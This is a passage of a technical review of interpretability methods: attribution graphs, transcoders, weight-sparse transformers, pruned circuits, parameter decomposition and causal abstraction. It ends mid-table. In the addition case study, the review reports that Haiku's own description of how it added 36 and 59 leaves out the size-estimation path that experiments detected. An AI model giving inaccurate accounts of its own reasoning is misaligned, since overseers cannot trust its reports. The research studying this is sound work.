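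Next, the researchers replace every MLP with the transcoder's estimates to create a replacement model. An error in one layer alters the input to the next, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models on prompts that the research model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. The best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of these prompts.

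To explain a particular answer, researchers need a closer match, so they adapt the replacement model to one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns (how much weight each head gives each token), the numbers its normalisation steps divide by, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate. They then hold all three fixed. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output, but that isn't evidence that it uses the same mechanism, because the recorded differences, called error terms, make up for whatever the transcoder missed. The match also holds only for that one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

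With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's effect on the input of any later feature is proportional to its activation. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

the source's activation times a weight. The weight measures how well what s writes matches what t looks for:

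w(s→t) = Σ d(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e(t).

The vector d(s, ℓ) is what s writes at layer ℓ, e(t) is the pattern that t detects, and J is a matrix describing how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from layer ℓ to t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before t. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary transcoders, so its sum has only one term.

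An invented graph shows the arithmetic with three nodes: a feature for Texas, a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and the logit of "Austin".

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas → say "Austin" | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Texas → logit | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Say "Austin" → logit | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The input to each node is the sum of its incoming edges. The say-"Austin" feature receives 2, and if its threshold is 1.5, it switches on with an activation of 2. The logit receives 1 + 3 = 4. As with attribution patching, large changes can make the estimate wrong. For example, halving the Texas feature keeps the say-"Austin" feature off, so the logit falls to 0.5 rather than the estimated 2.

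Real graphs can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To decide which nodes to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering its target. If the matrix N holds these shares, the influence along all paths is

B = N + N² + N³ + …,

where N covers direct connections, N² covers paths of two edges, and so on. In the example, Texas supplies a quarter of the logit's input directly and all the input of the feature that supplies the other three quarters. Its total influence is 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1. With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, typically a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

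Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group them by hand as the last step in building the graph. When the model turned "The National Digital Analytics Group" into an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the team grouped the three together. Grouping depends on the researcher's judgement, and no automatic method the team tried could make all the groupings it needed.

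### Scoring and testing a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from readable nodes and how much from error terms. The **completeness score** is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The **replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms.

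Suppose a graph is a single chain from the token "Dallas" through the two features above to the logit, and an error term supplies 20% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is 0.8, since 80% of every input is accounted for. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51, because each step loses a fifth of what remains. Longer chains therefore get lower replacement scores, which is one reason to prefer cross-layer features. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and the graph from ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

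Pruned nodes count as errors too. On another acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

Neither score shows that the original model works as the graph describes, so researchers also change features in the original model and record the effects on later features and the answer. They usually keep the attention patterns fixed, which guarantees that some predictions hold. If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, changing what A writes must change B's input, because the researchers calculated the edge from the same vectors and connections. The experiment tests the graph by checking whether the change in B goes on to affect a later feature, C, and the answer.

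Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are better guides to short-range effects than to long-range ones. The team's case studies were also easier to pass as tests, because they changed whole groups of features and usually reported the range of layers where the change had the most effect.

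### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both an indirect path from Dallas to Austin and a direct one. On the indirect path, features for Dallas fed features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" fed others that promote the name of some capital. Both the Texas features and these capital-naming features then fed features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also fed the "Austin" features directly.

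Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and Haiku then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made Haiku complete the sentence with something that was not a capital. The team had fixed the labels and groups before running these experiments, so it could not adjust them to fit the results.

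For a more specific test, the team made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features where the Texas ones had been. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state features would not have changed its answer. Swapping in features for places that were not US states also worked, but some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

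### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Labels for addition features are unusually easy to check because the researchers could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

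Between the features for the inputs and those for the sum lay features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show that the network needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs, so for any such feature f, before the threshold,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

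If a feature for "the sum is 5" is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Detecting a sum therefore takes at least two steps.

Inhibiting the features for either last digit disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. With the features for 6 inhibited, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Inhibiting the features for 9 should then have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. So the experiments support the separation into two paths better than they support an exact account of how the digits combine.

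When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation had the same features as before. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The graph leaves some of the computation unexplained, so it doesn't rule out a carrying step elsewhere. But Haiku's explanation leaves out the estimate of the sum's size that the experiments detected.

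The feature for 6 plus 9 also fired on text that contained no written sum. In a list of academic references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs a general step, which would have been hard to guess from its activity on sums alone.

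Even here the labels were easy to get wrong. Before checking all the sums, Ameisen and colleagues read texts that activated the 6-plus-9 feature and mistook it for a feature for sums ending in 5.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even those describe only a small part of what the model does.

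Others have reproduced the method on open models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software for training cross-layer transcoders and tested it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, and the graphs had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores are higher than those in Anthropic's example above, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the transcoders are better. Training the Llama transcoder took 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

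A task whose mechanism is already known provides a stricter test of circuit tracing. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the one in the prompt and suppress years before it. The replacement model chose the same token as the original 59% of the time, with 79 features active per token.

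The graph did lead to relevant features, but they split up the comparison differently. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings from about 10 to 30. Goodfire suggests that many similar features may cover the other ranges. A graph built from such features can identify what matters on one prompt but mislead readers about how the neurons perform the comparison in general.

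### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then doesn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that information came from the earlier "Sally", and leaves out the more interesting step of how the model found that token.

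Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. An attention score is a product of the current token's vector x, a fixed matrix W and the earlier token's vector z. If SAEs rewrite each vector as a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

xᵀWz = Σ a(i) a(j) × v(i)ᵀ W v(j) + terms for biases and errors.

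Here v(i) is the vector of a feature at the current token, and v(j) is the vector of a feature at the earlier token. If their activations are 2 and 3 and the product of their vectors with W is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The team also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge. There are too many possible routes through heads between distant layers to do this, so they train SAEs at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. The drawback is that effects passing through an MLP are not linear, whereas they were with transcoders.

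On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to names, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. The team removed the aunt-and-uncle signal from the "Sally" token, but only where these heads used it to decide where to attend. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The team had to edit 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the others. Later heads apparently compensate for the edit, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

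The method also clarified how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Certain heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. Weakening these features on the option "1945" and adding them to a wrong option shifted the model's choice. However, the method explains each token's score separately, while a head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of the others. Finding out why a head gave a token little attention still requires manual inspection.

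Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, approach the same problem without training a dictionary. They split the space in which an attention head compares tokens into a few components that people can interpret. A token gets a high score when its features align with the current token's features in one of these components. Draye and colleagues' software still freezes attention in the graphs it produces.

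### Error terms and silent features

An error term feeds later nodes but has no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace the refusal to its source. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training. Shi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in circuits of learned features that predate attribution graphs. The part of these circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error terms severely disrupted the model.

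Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining an answer about a famous person therefore requires knowing that the "unable to answer" features would otherwise have been active. The team found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", which works only if someone already suspects which comparison to make.

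### From one prompt to a general wiring diagram

Each graph describes one prompt, and the features involved can change from prompt to prompt even when the mechanism seems the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders had more specific features. Comparing graphs feature by feature could therefore make one mechanism look like several.

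Reading the connections between features directly from the weights would be better, since the weights are the same for every prompt. The strength of a direct connection, V, is the dot product of the vector one feature writes and the vector another detects. But superposition can give unrelated features a nonzero connection. For example, three features that share two dimensions can point at best 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Connections that are useless or harmful side effects of this crowding are called interference weights.

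In a sample of about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the very largest connections in the research model joined features that were never active together. They tried rescaling each connection by how the two features behave on real text:

V × E[a(s) a(t)] / E[a(t)],

where E is the average over tokens. This removed many puzzling connections, but it works badly for inhibition. If one feature always keeps another silent, the two are never active together, and the formula sets a connection that matters to zero.

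Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, demonstrate the problem in a trained one-layer transformer. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN", whose largest direct connection to the output promotes "utions", an ending that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh this connection, so it has little effect on the predictions, and the effect it does have makes them worse.

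They measured each connection's effectiveness (how much it changes the output probabilities) and its helpfulness (how much the loss rises without it). Ranking connections by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place. Almost all of the most effective connections were helpful, but a connection's size alone was a poor guide. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01.

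Removing 70% of the connections still leaves a diagram with about 100 million, because writing out every connection separately had turned the model's 2.9 million weights into 331 million. In a random sample, nearly half of all connections were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the connections, about 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but the estimate does not account for how removing many connections might interact. They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient, and that a simple general diagram will probably need a better choice of features.

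### Reading graphs automatically

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features automatically for Gemma-2-2B. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and fixed rules label each feature by where it fires across them. For example, one feature fired on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which suggested that it detected that word. In the variations it fired on "is", "the" and "as", each time shortly before "capital", so the rules labelled it as promoting "capital".

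On the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. With every ungrouped feature counted as unexplained, the resulting graph scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A hand-labelled graph with only 21 features scored 0.70 and 0.30. Part of the improvement must come from including many more features.

To test whether the labels mean anything, Birardi and Paulo repeated the swap between states on a large scale. They suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, leaving attention free to change. As a control, they did the same with random features from outside the labelled groups, taking the same number from each layer. In 49 swaps to Texas, the model produced "Austin" 40 times with the automatic groups, 38 times with the hand-labelled Texas groups and never with the random features. Choosing the most influential features in the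 graph, regardless of their labels, worked at most 6 times.

They then tried every pair of states and three other kinds of question:

| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
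| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These rates come from a lenient test, because a swap counted as a success if any combination of the groups worked at any strength tried. The random features were also tried several times, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the rates. All four questions involve two steps of factual recall in one model. The low rate for painters could be due to poor labels, a poor graph or a poor transcoder.

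In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, though they rarely produced the intended new answer. A researcher who measured only this suppression would have concluded that the random features were the better explanation.

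## Can a simpler network stand in for the original?

Attribution graphs depend on transcoders, which only approximate the original MLPs. A more drastic approach is to train a network that is readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 to predict Python code, with nearly all the weights set to zero.

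In an ordinary, or dense, network, every neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the stream's vector). In a weight-sparse network, each neuron connects to only a few channels, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many channels or use more neurons for it than necessary.

After each training step, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can return if a later training step makes it large enough.

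### Pruning to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel.

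Each node has a mask, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if its activation is replaced with its average over the training text. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

where c sets the price of a node. The team usually compared circuits with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

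On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, since it worked with every other node fixed at its average value. The circuits were also necessary, because fixing only their nodes at their average values badly damaged performance.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, largely because modern processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but the team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of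 nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

### Counting brackets

The team picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each. One circuit closes strings with the matching quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron fires on any opening quote, while another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

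Another circuit decides whether to close a Python list with "]" or, if the list is inside another list, with "]]". It works in three steps:

1. The vector for the token "[" writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 adds these together to form an open-bracket detector.
2. This head attends almost equally to every token, so its output is the average of the detector over the whole context. It writes this average to a residual channel, where a larger value stands for deeper nesting.
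3. A head in layer 4 applies a threshold. Its attention can go to the tokens or to a "sink", a learned constant that absorbs attention when no token scores highly. If the depth signal is large enough to overcome the sink, the head promotes "]]".

Some invented numbers show how the averaging works. Let the detector be 1 on "[" and 0 on everything else, let the layer 4 head's score for the tokens be 100 times the average, and let the sink's score be 7.5. The share of attention that goes to the tokens is then

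e^score / (e^score + e^7.5).

| Context | "[" tokens | All tokens | Average | Attention to tokens | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 8% | "]" |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 92% | "]]" |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 8% | "]" (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray "[" | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 92% | "]]" (wrong) |

An average can't distinguish a shallow list from a deep one in a longer context, so the circuit predicts two errors, both of which the team confirmed. Unmatched brackets in a code comment before a flat list made the model answer "]]", and making a nested list very long made it answer "]". The second error occurred in both the complete model and the pruned circuit, and it closely followed the size of the depth signal.

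This is good evidence for the explanation, because the team had not used such inputs to find the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Those models may be averaging too, but other mechanisms could also get worse as a list grows.

The three steps leave out attention in layer 3, which amplifies the depth signal. The team scaled up the layer 2 signal to compensate. To check that this was reasonable, they replaced the layer 3 contribution in the full model with a linear function of the layer 2 signal. The loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so layer 3's contribution was mostly but not entirely redundant.

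### Describing one weight at a time

The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, but the explanation of the bracket task uses only a few of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of these models remain uninterpreted.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe single weights across all the text a model normally handles. They set a weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave the passages containing these tokens to a language model, which wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. One successful rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

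To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss).

Suppose the original loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. The researchers then restored the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. This should recover little if the rule has found the right places. For example, a loss of 2.009 would be a recovery of 0.1. A rule passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25. It also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applies would recover everything.

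| Model | Pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The strictest test makes the difference between sparse and dense models much clearer, because many rules for dense models had passed by luck. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed this test. One neuron in the code model fires on numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules, several of them for numbers with one, two or three digits.

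Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. Some may have a role that a short rule about neighbouring tokens can't express. Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Bridges to an existing model

A readable network does little to explain an existing dense one unless the two can be connected. Gao and colleagues tried to connect them with bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. Each attention layer and each MLP has a bridge before it. The bridge's encoder maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and its decoder does the reverse.

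The team trains the bridges and the sparse model together while keeping the dense model fixed. One part of the objective trains each bridge to predict one model's activations from the other's. Another part uses hybrid runs, which start in one model and cross a bridge into the other partway through, and penalizes the KL divergence between their output and the dense model's. Each hybrid run switches models only once, so training covers only a small part of the possible mixtures. A four-layer model has eight places to switch and 256 possible mixtures.

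In the first demonstration, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. The team calculated how the sparse model's channel for quote type would change if the quote were single. They used the bridge to map this change to the dense model and added it to that model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. The second demonstration used a channel that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which need a colon, from lines such as "return True", which don't. The edit made the dense model more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

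So a readable channel can lead to a direction that steers the dense model. This does not show that both models use the same circuit, and the evidence comes from only two hand-picked channels and one small dense model.

Another option is to make an existing model sparse, but this can change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes the attention of a dense GPT-2 model sparse. The important attention connections before and after this training matched more often than chance, but only to a limited extent. This was expected, since the aim was to reorganise the computation, not preserve it. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned vision transformers and found that their circuits had far fewer weights but no fewer nodes. Further training without pruning changed most other measures of interpretability about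 as much, so such comparisons need a dense model with the same extra training.

### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

Pruning can also give a misleading picture of a model that was sparse from the start. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. The replication replaced removed activations with zero instead of their average, which usually gave much smaller circuits, so its results may not all apply to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published.

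Choosing which nodes to remove can create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have. One test compared a real task, continuing a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, with a nonsense version in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense version, yet pruning found a circuit for it that was more than 95% accurate. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

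Some nodes also changed roles. In a circuit for a simplified version of the IOI task, one node's activation at the end of the prompt indicated the gender of the first name. In the full model, that activation did not depend on the name at all. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focused on the name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only value channels that fire on names, so the head could copy nothing else.

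The simplified IOI task also showed how this can lead to wrong predictions. In prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the 77 resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

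Normalisation, which also contributes to self-repair, partly explains how such small circuits get a low loss. Suppose the final residual vector has length 10 and ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer. Normalisation divides by the length, so the signal is 5/10 = 0.5. If pruning keeps two of these nodes and shrinks the vector to length 2, the signal is still 1/2 = 0.5. One remedy is to freeze normalisation at the full model's values, as is done in attribution graphs. The signal then falls to 1/10 = 0.1, and the circuit needs more nodes to get a low loss.

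Freezing normalisation produced much larger circuits. These circuits handled names of the same gender better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. Freezing normalisation therefore removes one shortcut but does not guarantee that the circuit is faithful.

These results count against the pruning method, but not necessarily against weight-sparse training. Gao and colleagues say their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get good results when they replaced the removed activations with values from random inputs instead of averages. They argue that averages are better than patching between matched prompts, because patching would miss the part of a circuit that copies a variable name if both prompts use the same name.

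### Simplified models in new conditions

Simplifications other than pruning can fail in the same way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. The second layer compares query and key vectors to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The team simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions along which they vary most.

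A simplified model that kept four of the 32 dimensions gave nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The strongest directions mainly captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. The new patterns required finer distinctions, some of which the simplification had removed.

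A different simplification erred in the opposite direction. It gave all of the attention to the highest-scoring token, as the original nearly does, and matched the original on familiar and new patterns. But when the nesting was deeper than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original's accuracy on deep nesting.

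The team found a similar gap in models trained on Java. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, particularly when the task was to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, left 75% of the predictions for repeated names unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in the other languages. The team found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. They simplified only one component at a time, so simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences.

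### Splitting the weights of a dense network

Parameter decomposition takes a dense network as it is and splits its weights into simpler parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) splits into one part that writes twice the first input to the first output and another that writes the sum of the inputs to the second output. On the input (1, −1), that sum is 0, so the second part is unnecessary. Unlike a transcoder's features, these parts and a small remainder add up exactly to the original weights.

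To find useful parts, the method trains a second network to predict how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a part's importance is g, the method multiplies the part by a factor m, with

g ≤ m ≤ 1,

and requires the output to stay close to the original. A part with an importance of 1 must stay as it is, while one with an importance of 0 may be removed wholly or partly. The training also rewards solutions that need few parts for each token.

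The choice of m matters a great deal. Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so ordinary pruning can treat them as unnecessary, but removing either one alone changes it by 3. A method that always removes all the supposedly unnecessary parts together could create a separate part for each training example and reproduce all the outputs without explaining any of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the approach, therefore chose the factors at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also search for the factors that do the most damage, which they call adversarial ablation.

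They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Allowing more parts hardly changed how many were used, whereas transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew. With all the parts, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important parts, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original had reached after roughly a tenth of its training.

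The team also pruned these parts for single predictions, which allows a comparison between adversarial ablation and the usual kind. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning kept six parts, and with these alone the probability rose to 0.895. The six parts formed two sensible paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb. But when the team searched for damaging ways to ablate the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A 14-part circuit found with random ablation did no better under the same test. Pruning with both random and adversarial ablation kept 150 parts, and the probability under adversarial ablation was 0.443.

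In another example, the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Ordinary pruning kept 14 parts and adversarial pruning kept 158. Removing the outputs of layer 1 attention from the original model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When the team removed the same outputs from the 158-part circuit under ordinary ablation, with all the parts outside it switched off, the probability stayed close to 1. Under adversarial ablation it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015, so ordinary ablation had hidden the importance of layer 1.

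Circuits found with adversarial ablation are more trustworthy but larger and much harder to read, and the team traced only the main paths through them. It is also unclear how thorough the search for damaging ablations should be. The KL divergence between the decomposed model and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Some of that damage may come from combining small amounts of noise in parts that hardly matter, so a test that is too strict could reject a good explanation. To limit this, the team made the search use the same ablations for a whole batch of text.

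The parts can also guide a direct edit to the weights. The team found one active mainly on the first character of emoticons and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o", so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the edit. The team had chosen this behaviour because a few parts seemed devoted to it.

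Larger models may be much harder to decompose. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that Bushnaq and colleagues' approach performed poorly on Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b. On the paper's interpretability scale, the parts scored 0.34 to 0.37 for GPT-2 but only 0.20 to 0.22 for Qwen.

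## How can a proposed algorithm be matched to a network?

With attribution graphs and pruned circuits, a researcher starts from a network's parts and tries to recognise an algorithm in them. In causal abstraction, the researcher starts from a proposed algorithm, pairs its variables with parts of the network, changes both in the same way and compares the algorithm's output with the network's.

*Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, 2023) treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and recalculating whatever depends on it. The algorithm may have three or four variables and the network many thousands, so each variable in the algorithm usually corresponds to a large group of activations.

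### Swapping an intermediate sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z. It might first calculate s = x + y and then s + z, or it might add y and z first, or add all three at once. We can't tell which from its answers, since they are the same in every case.

An interchange intervention can separate these possibilities. It uses two inputs, called the base and the source. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3), whose answer is 6, and the source is (4, 5, 7), whose answer is 16. In the proposed algorithm, s is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Running the base with s set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the answer to either input.

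The researcher then makes the same change in the network by patching the activations that supposedly hold s from the source run into the base run. Unlike in ordinary patching, the algorithm predicts the exact output for each pair of inputs. The result depends on what the copied activations really hold:

| What the copied activations hold | Output |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
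| y + z | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| x + y + z | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

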